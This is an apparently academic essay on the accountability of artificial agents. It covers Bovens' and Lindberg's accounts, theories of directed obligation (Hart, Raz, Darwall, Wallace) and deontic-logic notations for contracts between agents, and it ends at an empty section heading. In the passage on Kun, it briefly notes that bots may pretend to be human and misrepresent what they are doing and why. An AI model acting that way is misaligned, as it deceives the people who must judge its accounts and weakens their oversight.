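# Accountability of artificial agents and the obligations they owe to others

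## What does it mean for an artificial agent to be accountable?

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct to the other, who may judge the explanation and require a remedy. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085, as Bovens (2007) recounts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, William I made the property holders of England give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Now citizens instead demand accounts from those who govern them. Much earlier, in ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and an official who failed could face a jury trial and be exiled or put to death.

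In those cases a human being explains. An artificial agent is a software or robotic system that chooses actions toward goals without step-by-step human direction. Suppose a bank runs a program that collects a loan applicant's documents, checks her credit record and decides whether to approve the loan. The program is an artificial agent, and the bank is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an artificial agent acts.

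An artificial moral agent is an artificial agent that follows moral standards, or one that people may properly judge by them; authors differ on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which predates today's language-model agents, gives the example of a bomb disposal robot that must choose which bomb to defuse first to keep casualties low. The entry also describes the philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents. A cash machine is an "implicit" ethical agent because its designers built concern for security into it. An "explicit" ethical agent works out the right action from an ethical model. A "full" ethical agent can make ethical judgments and justify them, much as people do, and Moor, writing in 2006, thought that no computer qualified. Justifying one's judgments to others is also a large part of accountability.

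### The parts of the relation

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a social relation between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and consequences may follow for the actor. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, a political scientist's attempt to rescue the concept from overuse, arrives at nearly the same place. He announces four defining characteristics and then lists five, since he counts the right to demand an explanation and the right to sanction separately. With those two rights together under "powers", the relation has four parts:

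- an account-giver, who must explain its conduct (the bank, or possibly its program);
- an account-taker, who may demand the explanation and judge it (a financial regulator, say);
- a domain, the range of conduct that the demand covers (lending decisions, but not the bank's choice of office furniture);
- powers to demand the explanation and to impose consequences.

Lindberg calls the account-taker the "principal". The term suits voters and ministers, who delegate power and later ask how it was used, but it is misleading in other cases. Bovens points out that courts and professional associations call people to account without having delegated anything to them. Similarly, when a bank uses a program to decide on loans, the bank is the program's principal, but a refused applicant may have the better complaint. Whether she has standing to press it depends on whether someone had an obligation to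 her in particular, which philosophers call a directed obligation.

Lindberg sets two further conditions that matter for machines. First, the account-giver must have some discretion. Puppets who merely extend another's will are not proper objects of accountability, he argues, though they sometimes become scapegoats. A program that only transmits a loan officer's decision is a puppet in this sense, while one that makes its own assessment of the application is at least a candidate for accountability. Second, there must be a standard of acceptable conduct and some evidence of whether the account-giver met it. Lindberg's counterexample is a political patron whose clients get occasional favours but have no clear expectations to hold him to and no way to check what he does for others.

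Bovens and Lindberg disagree about what the power to sanction must cover. Lindberg requires only that the account-taker can punish a failure to explain. An ombudsman meets this requirement because he can go to court if an official refuses to provide information, even though he typically cannot penalise the official for a bad decision. Bovens requires that the conduct itself can have consequences, but these may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may come from someone other than the forum, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Lindberg's requirement seems too weak for software. Having to explain a decision is time-consuming and embarrassing for a human official, so the duty alone exerts some pressure. A program can hand over its complete records with almost no effort, so it would pass Lindberg's test even if nobody could ever do anything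 about its decisions.

### From the demand to the remedy

The most convenient description of the accountability process comes from Thomas Schillemans, who compared research on public accountability across six academic disciplines. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) adopt it for multi-agent systems, in which several artificial agents interact, sometimes with people as well.

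Schillemans distinguishes three phases of accountability. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct and performance. For example, a bank tells the regulator which data its program used and which rule led to an applicant's refusal. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report, asks for more information and raises doubts, and the account-giver answers and defends itself. The regulator might ask why a gap in employment counted so heavily, or whether the program's data showed that the applicant had been on parental leave. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

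A sanction, which penalises whoever was responsible, is one of four kinds of remedy that Cranefield and Oren take from Elizabeth Gibbons, who wrote about children's rights and public services for UNICEF. The most common is redress, in which the responsible party corrects the error or finds another way to provide what the person should have had, so the applicant gets her loan. Compensation pays her for the harm, such as the higher interest she paid another lender in the meantime. A guarantee of non-repetition is meant to prevent the error from happening again, and it can involve new rules, better training, closer monitoring and full public disclosure of what happened.

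Remedies do not always presuppose fault. Cranefield and Oren mention a contractor who demonstrably followed every safety regulation and has no case to answer, but the tribunal still recommends extra precautions to prevent another accident. Some of the four kinds of remedy are therefore easier to apply to a program than others. Engineers can reverse a program's decision or rewrite its rule without first deciding whether it deserves blame. Compensation and sanctions are harder to apply, since compensation has to come from someone with money and a sanction only works on someone who has something to lose.

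### What accountability is not

People use several related words in place of "accountability", both in ordinary speech and in a fair amount of scholarship, but each of these words can apply where there is no accountability.

Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning that an agent has a task to see to, or backward-looking, meaning that an outcome is attributable to it. Accountability is different from both. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Melvin Dubnick, in which someone gets on a bus and does not take the empty seat between two strangers, who start talking and later marry. That person is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever call on them to account for it. Similarly, in project managers' responsibility charts, several people may be responsible for working on an activity, but exactly one person, who has the authority to say yes or no, is accountable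 for it.

Answerability is the part of accountability that requires an actor to respond when someone demands an explanation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term for the opening step, in which the actor gives its reasons, whereas Bovens connects it with the questioning that follows. In either sense, answerability can exist without judgment or sanctions. Bovens describes public panels and client groups that question agency officials but often cannot pass judgment or impose sanctions. Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren summarise, counts this as a "soft" form of accountability and reserves the "hard" form for cases where someone can sanction or compensate.

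Liability, unlike accountability, does not require an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helen Nissenbaum describes liability as a search for someone to blame and make pay, after which everyone else is excused. Accountability in her sense extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome. If the bank sends the refused applicant a cheque on condition that she drops her questions, it has dealt with its liability without accounting for the refusal.

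Transparency does not involve answering to anyone in particular. If the bank published the program's code and an anonymised log of all its decisions, anyone could read them, but nobody would be responsible for scrutinising them and the bank would not have to answer readers' questions. Bovens therefore treats open government and freedom of information as prerequisites for accountability, but denies that they amount to it.

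Control, finally, is broader than accountability. Orders, financial incentives and laws all steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify what they do. For example, the bank would be exercising control if it deleted its lending program, even if the program never had to explain its decisions to anyone.

The last case bears on a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which the encyclopedia entry also covers. They hold that artificial agents, like dogs, can be morally accountable without being morally responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can do something morally significant, and people correct or punish a dog that misbehaves, but they do not hold the dog morally responsible. On Bovens's definition, however, correcting a dog is not accountability, because the dog neither owes nor gives an explanation. Floridi and Sanders use the word for a much less demanding relation, so their claim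 is weaker than it would be under Bovens's definition.

### How deep does the disagreement go?

Such shifts in meaning are common. Marcel Kaba, cited by Cranefield and Oren, reviewed 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations and found 113 distinct conceptions of it, with the number rising sharply over time. Lindberg counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature he read, and wondered whether scholars would soon give the word up. Differences between languages add to the confusion. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent of the word, and do not separate accountability from responsibility as English does.

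These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Part of the variety comes from an ambiguity that Bovens identifies in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. Some authors treat accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality that officials or organisations show in their behaviour. Others treat it as a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can call another to account. Authors who mean the virtue will disagree about its content as long as they disagree about good conduct. Those who mean the mechanism agree much more, and Schillemans describes a minimal consensus: accountability is about answering to those with a legitimate claim, it relates one party to another on whose behalf it performs tasks, it looks back at what has happened, and it concerns behaviour and results. Even this consensus does not fit every case, since a defendant does not perform tasks for the courts that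 Bovens mentions. But most of Lindberg's subtypes differ in who demands the account, how much control they have and in which direction the demand runs, and these differences are compatible with a common core.

For artificial agents, it is more useful to treat accountability as a mechanism than as a trait of character. We can check whether someone can question a lending program about a particular domain, with consequences attached, but it is much less clear whether the program has an accountable character.

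### What accountability is for

The oldest view is that accountability is a means of control. Richard Mulgan, whom Cranefield and Oren quote, sees its core as making subordinates act as their superiors wish. Bovens adds that accountability helps prevent concentrations of power and makes institutions learn. Officials who expect questions look for better ways of working, and because the process is public, others in similar positions find out what people expect of them. A third strand of research concerns trust. Citizens who distrust a government impose accountability obligations on it, and institutions that meet these obligations give evidence of competence, which can in time raise trust.

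Cranefield and Oren think that most of this carries over to software, except for preventing concentrations of power, which they consider probably less relevant to multi-agent systems than to human society. A rational agent that may face a sanction will prioritize the goals it must account for, and an account-taker can give it better plans after the inquiry.

James March and Johan Olsen observed that people who expect to account for themselves grow more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren acknowledge this drawback but suggest that autonomous systems designed to reason about accountability should avoid it, because it stems from human psychology. But human psychology may not be the cause, since any rational agent that devotes more resources to the goals for which it must account has fewer left for everything else.

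### Two readings

The definition can be read in two ways when it is applied to an artificial agent. In the first, people answer for the agent. The parties are human beings and organisations, and the agent's behaviour is part of the domain, which is what the parties talk about. In the second, the agent is itself a party, as either account-giver or account-taker.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the standard definition of accountability to present-day AI. It requires that a forum be able to request information from the agent, discuss that information with it and sanction it. Kun finds that in too many cases people can do none of these things. His example is the Houston school district, which used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' progress on standardised tests. The scores influenced dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could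 find out how the software produced them, so not even the first condition, access to information, was met. The teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced, and the district stopped using it.

Kun's example of success is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job candidates. A team of outside researchers checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which harm occurs if employers hire from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They also checked whether demographic data had leaked into the models' inputs. The company passed, with qualifications. But Kun observes that the auditors evaluated the material among themselves and skipped the debate. The only possible sanction was publication of the results, and the company had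 30 days to fix any problems beforehand.

In the audit, moreover, the company's employees explained the software. Kun wavers on who should give the explanations. He complains that people cannot question the AI, but in his remedy the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", typically its developer or operator. That is the object reading, and it does not require a machine that can talk. Being able to talk would not be enough either. Kun warns of bots that pretend to be human and misrepresent what they are doing and why. A current chatbot will readily produce an answer when asked to justify itself, but the account-taker then has to establish whether the answer is true.

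Cranefield and Oren choose the participant reading and explicitly set aside the human organisations that develop and deploy AI. They ask what an agent would need in order to work out what its accountability obligations require, give accounts to others, demand accounts from them and improve as a result. They focus on open systems, where agents with different owners and goals meet without a protocol written in advance, and use a fictional team of rescue robots as an example. Their proposal concerns what accountability would accomplish and leaves aside whether it is an ethical imperative, so an agent could take part without anyone having shown that it deserves blame.

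An artificial agent can be accountable while the organization that uses it remains accountable too. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters, so everyone in the middle both gives and receives accounts. In a similar chain, a lending program could report to a loan officer while the bank still answered to the regulator. These two kinds of accountability conflict when the bank passes on the program's explanation as its own and declines to add to it. Nissenbaum had already listed the habit of blaming the computer as a barrier to accountability in the 1990s, before computers could produce such explanations.

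## What makes an obligation owed to one party in particular?

If a bank refuses someone a loan for a bad reason, anyone who reads about it in a newspaper can disapprove of the bank. If the bank also broke an obligation it had to the applicant, she can complain on her own behalf and expect the bank to put things right with her. Philosophers have mostly studied such directed obligations in the simpler case of a promise between two people.

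Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, starts from a promise to help someone called Stephanie move house. If Tom makes this promise and then stays in bed all day, he does something wrong, and he also wrongs Stephanie. Her neighbour may be annoyed too, because the removal van blocks his drive for longer, but Tom has not wronged him. Not all directed obligations come from promises. Jonker adds that burning down Stephanie's house would wrong her even if the arsonist had never met her.

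The philosopher Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, calls judgments like "Tom did wrong" monadic, because they are about one agent, and judgments like "Tom wronged Stephanie" bipolar, because they connect two. A judgment can mention a second person and still be monadic. In Thompson's example, you answer someone's unjustly intrusive question with a lie. You may well be ashamed of having lied to him, but you have not wronged him; he is "the occasion, not the victim" of your failing.

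Thompson finds the same contrast in law. A civil suit has a name like *X v. Y*. The plaintiff claims that the defendant wronged her, and if she wins, she gains a right against him to restitution. In a criminal trial, the verdict "guilty" applies to only one person. There may be a victim, but the charge could have the same form if the thing harmed were a rare bird or an old building.

Explanations of why people should keep promises can easily miss this contrast. John Rawls derived the obligation from fairness. Anyone who willingly accepts the benefits of a fair practice, such as promising, must do what the practice requires. A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected that everyone who shares the practice could then accuse Tom of breaking its rules, just as Stephanie can, and the theory doesn't distinguish her from the rest. Thompson thinks Rawls could repair the theory by separating practices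 that bind people to one another from practices like recycling, which bind them to produce a public good.

Directed obligations also exist outside morality. Thompson imagines a version of the Roman Empire in which an enslaved Scythian has no legal claims against anyone, but can hold his master to the rules when they play chess. Certain corporations can sue in the imperial courts, but the local courts do not recognise them. Law, etiquette and games can determine who can wrong whom without settling anyone's moral status. This helps people who write obligations between software agents into a formal language, because they do not have to decide whether the agents have moral status. Morality has no rulebook that determines who the parties are, and Thompson doubts that Hume, Aristotle or Kant can explain what takes its place.

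### What a claim-holder can do

The standard vocabulary comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Lawyers used "right" for several different things, which Hohfeld distinguished and paired with correlatives. A right in the strict sense, now usually called a claim, is paired with a duty. Stephanie has a claim against Tom that he help her exactly when Tom has a duty to Stephanie to help her. A power is an ability to change someone's claims and duties, and it is paired with that person's liability to have them changed. Hohfeld also paired privileges with "no-rights" and immunities with disabilities.

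Thompson points out that a claim and its corresponding duty are the same relation described from each side. Hohfeld's scheme therefore cannot explain why Tom owes his duty to Stephanie in particular. Saying that she has a claim against him only restates that he owes her the duty, just as saying that McKinley is shorter than Everest only restates that Everest is taller.

A claim usually brings a number of entitlements with it. Stephen Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, whose term for a directed obligation is "bipolar obligation", describes what someone like Stephanie can do and her neighbour cannot:

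- demand that Tom keep his promise;
- waive her claim, which releases him from it;
- complain if he breaks it, and expect an apology;
- seek compensation;
- forgive him, or decline to.

Waiving is a power in Hohfeld's sense. Stephanie can end Tom's duty by telling him not to bother, whereas Tom can end it only by turning up and carrying boxes. The entitlements that follow a breach also belong to her personally. Darwall imagines a victim who finds an admission of guilt and sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary. He argues that this is not an apology, because an apology must be addressed to someone who can accept or refuse it. Similarly, the neighbour cannot forgive Tom for letting Stephanie down.

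### Four accounts of direction

What makes a duty owed to one party and not another? May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, calls this a "direction problem" and surveys three kinds of answer, based on control, interests and demands. He concludes that we cannot reject any of them out of hand but all three face serious difficulties. R. Jay Wallace has since defended a different kind of answer, which treats the relation between the parties as basic.

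Most of the difficulty in explaining what makes an obligation owed to one party in particular comes from two cases. In the first, Tom promises Maria that he will look after her elderly mother while Maria is abroad. The mother benefits, but Tom made the promise to Maria. The second case is the duty not to hit an infant. Most people think we owe this duty to the infant, although she can neither waive it nor demand that anyone observe it.

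On the control theory, also called the will or choice theory and associated with H. L. A. Hart, a duty is owed to whoever controls it. This gives the right result for Maria. If she calls to say that her brother will look after their mother instead, Tom is released from his duty, even if the mother would have preferred Tom. The theory handles infants badly because they control nobody's duties, and Hart was prepared to accept that babies have no rights. A defender might reply that guardians exercise control for them, but a guardian cannot give a stranger permission to hit the infant, so nobody seems to have the power to waive that duty. And if a guardian's control were enough, we would seem to owe the duty to the guardian.

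Thompson raises a deeper problem for the control theory. In a traditional Jewish wedding, as he describes it, the bride does not sign the marriage contract, but those present watch her for signs of despair, and if they see any, the wedding is off. The wedding depends on her will, yet she does not seem to have any legal power over the groom or her father. Hart needs to exclude such cases, and the obvious way is to require consent that one person gives to another, rather than just not minding what the other does. But consent in this sense is itself directed, so the theory may define "duty to" correctly and still not explain where the directedness comes from.

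In *Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz bases rights on interests. On his definition, X has a right if X is capable of having rights and some aspect of X's well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold someone else to be under a duty. This definition easily covers infants, because an infant's interest in not being hurt is an excellent reason for a duty not to hit her. Maria's case is harder, because she can release Tom even though her mother has the most obvious interest in his help. Raz's defenders can answer that Maria has her own interest in being able to count on promises made to her. That seems true, but much of this interest is an interest in having a say over what Tom does, and the theory then starts to resemble Hart's.

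An interest can also ground a duty without giving its owner a right. Frances Kamm, whom Thompson cites, supposes that one person has a duty to help another by praying to God for his recovery. The patient's interest is the reason for the duty, but he may have no right that someone else relate to God in this way. Kamm concludes that Raz has left out the crucial requirement that the duty be owed to the right-holder. Thompson suspects instead that Raz's definition already contains this requirement, hidden in the words "sufficient reason". He compares this to Leibniz's attempt to split "Paris loves Helen" into two statements about one person each, "Paris loves" and "by that very fact Helen is loved", where the words "by that very fact" still connect the two people.

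According to demand theories, an obligation is owed to whoever has the standing to demand that it be performed. Joel Feinberg imagined a society called Nowheresville. In Darwall's version, people think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless he wants it or does not mind, but nobody thinks he has authority over his own feet. His preferences affect what others should do in roughly the way the weather does. Feinberg thought this society lacks the activity of claiming, which "gives rights their special moral significance". Margaret Gilbert and John Skorupski have defended other versions of the demand theory.

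A demand theorist can say that Tom's promise entitles Maria, and not her mother, to insist that he come. (If Tom lets the mother rely on him, he may come to owe her an obligation too, but it would have a separate ground, and Maria could not waive it.) Demand theorists can also allow for claims that the holder may press but not waive, which are awkward for control theorists. Infants remain a problem, because an infant's crying gets people's attention but does not assert that she is entitled to anything. Adults other than her guardians can make demands for her. Any passer-by may demand that a father stop hitting his child, though the father does not owe the duty to the passer-by. We might say that the passer-by makes the demand in the child's name, but we know whose name he should use only because we already know to whom the father owes the duty.

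In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, an interview about his book *The Moral Nexus*, Wallace (2019) says that if you promise to comment on a friend's manuscript over the summer, your obligation and your friend's claim form a "normative nexus" between you. He holds that all interpersonal morality has this structure. On his view, you owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, though you have promised them nothing, and you owe it to people who do not exist yet not to leave them an uninhabitable planet.

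Kumar (2020), in *The Moral Nexus*, a review of Wallace's book, reports that Wallace treats the nexus as a "theoretical primitive", which he does not reduce to anything simpler, and supports it by what it helps to explain. Wallace wants to explain, among other things, why an obligation rules options out instead of counting as one more consideration. He also wants to explain why the obligation is the agent's own, so that you may not break your promise to spend the afternoon persuading five other people to keep theirs, and why the claim-holder may resent a breach.

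Wallace also adapts a method from Scanlon for working out who has which claims. If some conduct would affect someone's personal interests, and those interests would make it reasonable for a person in her position to reject any principle that permitted it, then she has a claim that people comply with a principle forbidding it. An infant's interests easily meet this test. According to Kumar, Wallace holds that others can wrong even human beings who never develop the capacity for moral thought.

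The promise to Maria is less straightforward. Her mother will go without care if Tom stays away, so her mother seems to have good grounds for rejecting a principle that would allow him to. But if those grounds gave her mother a claim, Maria could not release Tom from the promise on her own, and ordinarily she can. Wallace needs a way to distinguish Maria's interest in the promise from her mother's interest in the care, and the method as Kumar describes it does not obviously supply one.

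Another objection is that a primitive relation, one we cannot analyse further, explains too little about why Tom's duty is owed to Stephanie. Rowan Cruft tries to give an analysis. He takes both duties and rights to consist of a specific network of reasons, some for the agent and others for the people around him. On his view, part of what makes something a duty is that an agent who wills against it deserves less respect from others in a distinctive way.

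None of these theories explains both cases on its own. Control accounts well for promises and interests for duties to infants, which suggests that direction may not have a single source. A promise gives the promisee a say over what someone else does, while the duty not to hit an infant protects her whether or not she has any say. A view that combines control and interests is less elegant than Hart's or Raz's, but it does not require us to deny that we have duties to infants or to treat Maria's mother as the promisee.

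### Demands and the authority to make them

Darwall's version of the demand theory is part of the larger account of morality in his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint*. The second-person standpoint is the point of view people take when they address demands to one another. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. One reason for him to move is that it hurts, which he could learn from your wince without your asking for anything. When you tell him to get off, you give him another kind of reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason.

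A demand of this sort presupposes that the speaker has the authority to make it, since otherwise it would be mere pressure. Following P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*, Darwall holds that it also presupposes that the person addressed can recognise the demand as legitimate and act accordingly. Strawson separates "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and guilt, which implicitly contain a demand, from "objective" ones like annoyance and disgust. You can be annoyed by a storm, but it would be confused to resent it, because a storm cannot recognise the demand that resentment contains.

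Only the party that has the duty needs this competence. Darwall allows that we may have directed obligations to very young children and to animals, who have none to us, although he sets such cases aside. The requirement therefore bears on whether software can owe anyone anything, but leaves open whether anyone can owe something to software.

Critics have questioned how far demands can explain moral obligation. A sergeant who orders her troops to fall in gives them a reason they did not have before. Moral obligations do not depend on such an announcement, since it is wrong to step on someone's feet even if he has never said they are off limits. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* presents this as a dilemma for Darwall, who holds both that second-personal address, such as a demand, gives people reasons they would otherwise lack and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this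 way. The paper considers two escapes, one of which uses Thompson's notion of bipolar normativity, and rejects both.

Darwall answers that a right does not depend on the right-holder actually claiming it. According to a review of his book, *The Second Person Standpoint*, he means that some demands are "in force" whether or not anyone utters them. This avoids the absurd result about feet, but it weakens the comparison with orders, because a demand that is in force although nobody has made it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary obligation.

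Darwall's distinction between two kinds of authority is more useful for understanding accountability. Stephanie has individual authority over Tom because she is the person he let down, and she can choose whether to use it. Everyone, including Tom, has representative authority, as a member of the moral community, to hold him to his moral obligations. No one has the discretion to waive this authority on the community's behalf and so exempt Tom from blame. Resentment expresses individual authority, and blame expresses representative authority. That is why Tom can blame himself, as people often do, but cannot lodge a complaint against himself.

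Darwall compares the two kinds of authority to civil and criminal law. A victim decides whether to sue for compensation, and if she chooses not to, the state generally cannot sue for her. But she does not decide whether the crime is prosecuted, even when it violated her own rights. Similarly, if the refused loan applicant accepts a settlement from the bank, she gives up her own complaint, but the financial regulator can still demand an explanation.

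### Does the claim or the standing come first?

Darwall and Wallace agree that Stephanie has both a claim against Tom and a special standing to complain about him. Darwall thinks this standing is part of what it is for Tom to have the duty to her, while Wallace thinks she has the standing because she has the claim.

Wallace's order is more natural when we ask why Stephanie, and not her neighbour, may complain. Tom promised to help her, so he owed her that help, and she may therefore object when he does not give it. In a passage that Darwall quotes, Wallace makes a related point about Robert Mugabe's persecution of dissidents in Zimbabwe. An outsider who is indignant at Mugabe assumes that he had good reason to treat his opponents humanely. But that reason does not come from the outsider's authority to demand it, and if anyone's authority matters here, it is the dissidents'.

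The case of infants also supports this view. The passer-by in the earlier example can speak for the child because the father owes it to the child not to hit her. If we instead derived the child's claim from a standing that she cannot use and that other people use for her, it would be hard to see why the claim was *hers*.

In reply, Darwall argues that to acknowledge the dissidents' complaint, Mugabe would have to accept that their resentment is warranted and that he is therefore culpable. Merely letting them shout at him or retaliate would not be enough. He can accept his culpability only by blaming himself, which means making a demand from a standpoint that anyone could share, not just from that of his victims. So the dissidents' individual authority cannot exist without the representative authority that everyone has. Since blame also involves demands and authority, Darwall concludes that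 these are more general than directed obligation and cannot be derived from it.

Wallace might deny that an outsider's blame of Mugabe presupposes any authority. Darwall objects that the blame would then either merely inform Mugabe of a moral standard or make a demand backed only by force. The first option leaves out the demand that Wallace himself finds in blame.

In a later paper, *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, Darwall grants for the sake of argument that every moral obligation is directed, but argues that people would still need an undirected notion of obligation. Suppose you have made one promise to A and another to B and cannot keep both. You have to decide which obligation is weightier. You owe one to A and the other to B, but you do not owe the weight of either obligation to anybody.

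The same paper compares two rescues. On the way to keeping a promise, you meet an accident victim who will die unless you give him one of your kidneys. Giving it would be admirable, but you have no obligation to, and you do not wrong him by refusing. If instead you pass a child drowning in a shallow pool, whom you could save by sacrificing your shoes, you wrong the child by walking on. You have strong moral reason to help in both cases. Darwall sees no way to explain the difference without assuming that leaving the child would be simply wrong and that keeping the kidney would not.

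These are good arguments that directed obligations are not self-sufficient, but they give less support to the claim that standing accounts for direction. Even if Mugabe cannot have wronged the dissidents without acting wrongly, we cannot tell from the wrongness of his actions whom he wronged. When Darwall does say who has individual authority, he names the obligee, who makes demands of the obligor "as the obligee". But the obligee is just the person to whom the other has the obligation, so we have to know the direction of the duty before we can identify who has the authority. Darwall could reasonably say that the two ideas depend on each other and that neither is prior, but then standing would no longer create the direction.

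His order of explanation has another problem. If Stephanie's authority cannot exist without the moral community's, her claim begins to look like something the community guarantees, but we wanted to respect her as someone who can make claims in her own right. Wallace's account of why it is Stephanie who may complain is more convincing, although accepting it means leaving the basic relation unexplained.

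### Obligations owed to nobody

Wallace's wider thesis, that interpersonal morality consists entirely of directed obligations, is much more doubtful. Darwall suggests that we may have an obligation, owed to no one, not to destroy beauty wantonly or foul the environment. Wallace can reply that these are not matters of interpersonal morality, but he cannot say this about Thompson's case of the lie to the intrusive questioner, where one person speaks to another and does wrong without wronging the listener.

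Kumar's counterexample is the duty of affluent people to help those in poverty. An affluent person who gives nothing acts wrongly, but the duty lets her choose whom to help and how, so no particular poor person seems able to say that she owed him help. Wallace responds by changing the content of the claim. Each person in need has a claim against each affluent person that she contribute her fair share to the common effort, not that she help him in particular. If she doesn't contribute, she wrongs all of them. Kumar finds this implausible. The claim is at least strange, since millions of people hold it against someone who has never heard of any of them, and none of them can ask her for anything specific.

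Kumar also thinks Wallace does not need it. A principle that let the affluent give nothing would be unjustifiable to people in need, given their reasons for wanting help. Someone who acts on such a principle fails to take those reasons seriously, and Kumar thinks this entitles the people in need to hold her accountable, even if she has wronged none of them.

Kumar applies the same reasoning to a woman who could greatly reduce the risk that her child will have serious impairments by taking a safe, free drug for six months before conceiving, but who conceives at once instead. It is hard to say that she wronged the child, who would never have existed if she had waited. Kumar still thinks the objection to what she did concerns how she relates to the child, and not just that the world contains more impairment than it might have.

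If Kumar is right, people can have standing to demand an account without holding a claim. Darwall reaches a similar result by arguing that any unexcused wrong is blameworthy from everyone's standpoint, whether or not it has a victim. But he specifies that he means the attitude of blame, so it does not follow that every member of the community may publicly accuse the wrongdoer or lodge an objection. Where nobody has a claim, people may generally agree that someone acted wrongly even though it is no one's place to question him. In criminal law, that role belongs to prosecutors, who act for the public and can begin without a victim's complaint.

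## How can an obligation between agents be written so that a breach shows?

If Tom promised to help Stephanie move and doesn't come, she knows he has broken his promise. Companies whose programs trade with each other have to write their obligations more explicitly, so that either company's program can work out who owes what to whom and whether the debtor has failed to provide it. Logicians and computer scientists have developed several notations for this, and they soon ran into the philosophers' problem of how to express that one party owes something to another party in particular.

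### Why a plain "ought" is not enough

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, traditionally uses an operator O, where O p means "it ought to be that p". Logicians usually interpret it with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. O p is true if p is true in every world that is ideal relative to ours. Suppose p is "the buyer has 200 sensors by Friday noon". If O p is true and the buyer has no sensors on Friday afternoon, something has gone wrong. But we cannot tell from the formula whether the supplier, the carrier or the buyer's warehouse should have prevented it, or who may complain.

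In the lecture slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) calls this kind of logic "zero-agent". A "one-agent" logic adds the party that has the obligation, so we can write that the supplier ought to deliver the sensors. This is Thompson's monadic judgment in symbols. The formula shows who failed, but it doesn't distinguish the buyer from a journalist who hears about the missed delivery. To give the buyer standing, the notation must include a second party.

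### Adding the other party

Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh proposed in 1995 to build a directed obligation out of two simpler statements. Tan and Thoen, in *Modeling the Dynamics of Transferable Obligations in Business Procedures*, reproduce their definition:

ᵢOⱼ(ᵢE A) =def ᵢO(ᵢE A) ∧ Oⱼ(ᵢE A)

The expression ᵢE A means that agent i brings about A. The index to the left of the obligation operator O stands for the bearer, who has to act, and the index to the right stands for the counterparty. Suppose i is the supplier, j is the buyer and A is the delivery. The supplier has an obligation to the buyer to deliver exactly when the supplier ought to deliver and, relative to the buyer, it ought to be that the supplier delivers. In terms of possible worlds, each party has its own set of ideal worlds, and the supplier delivers in every world in either set.

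*Directed Deadline Obligations in Agent-Based Business Contracts* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2010) distinguishes two theories of directed obligation. The benefit theory defines the counterparty as the party who is supposed to benefit, while the claimant theory defines it as the party who has a claim against the bearer of the obligation. Herrestad and Krogh's definition is closer to the benefit theory, and so to Raz's account of rights, because a buyer who is owed delivery is the counterparty only in the sense that delivery is part of how things ought to be for the buyer.

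The definition therefore wrongly counts Maria's mother as the counterparty of a promise that Tom made to Maria, because Tom ought to look after her and things are as they ought to be for her only if he does. Thompson's remark about "Paris loves Helen" applies here too, because the definition splits a relation into two statements joined by "and", and each can be true for reasons unrelated to the other.

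Tan and Thoen suggest that, from a legal point of view, we could see j as the claimant who can take a violation to court. That would give the right answer about Maria, but nothing in the definition mentions courts or complaints. Tan and Thoen (1998), in *A Logical Model of Directed Obligations and Permissions to Support Electronic Contracting*, went on to model permissions that hold between two parties as well as obligations, and a permission is what the claimant theory needs. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira give an adapted version of the claimant definition, which looks like this with i and j as before:

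Oᵢⱼ(f) =def Oᵢ(f) ∧ (¬f ⇒ Pⱼ(laᵢ))

Here f is what the bearer has to bring about, P stands for permission, and laᵢ is legal action against i. The supplier owes delivery to the buyer if the supplier ought to deliver and the buyer may, but need not, start legal action if the supplier fails to. This definition resembles the demand theory, with a lawsuit in place of a demand. The buyer's discretion over whether to sue is also part of what Hart meant by control, but the definition does not include the power to waive the obligation beforehand.

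The claimant definition is clearly better for showing a breach because it connects the failure to someone who may act on it, but it has two defects. First, if the arrow is the ordinary "if" of elementary logic, the statement "if the supplier does not deliver, then j may sue" is automatically true whenever the supplier does deliver. The definition would then imply that a punctual supplier had owed the delivery to everybody, so it needs a stronger conditional. Second, if an official body such as a consumer agency may sue suppliers that fail to deliver, it satisfies the definition even though the supplier owed the sensors to the buyer. Wallace's view would explain this second defect, since it holds that the buyer may sue because the supplier owed it the goods, whereas the definition tries to derive the obligation from the permission to sue.

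### Singh's commitments

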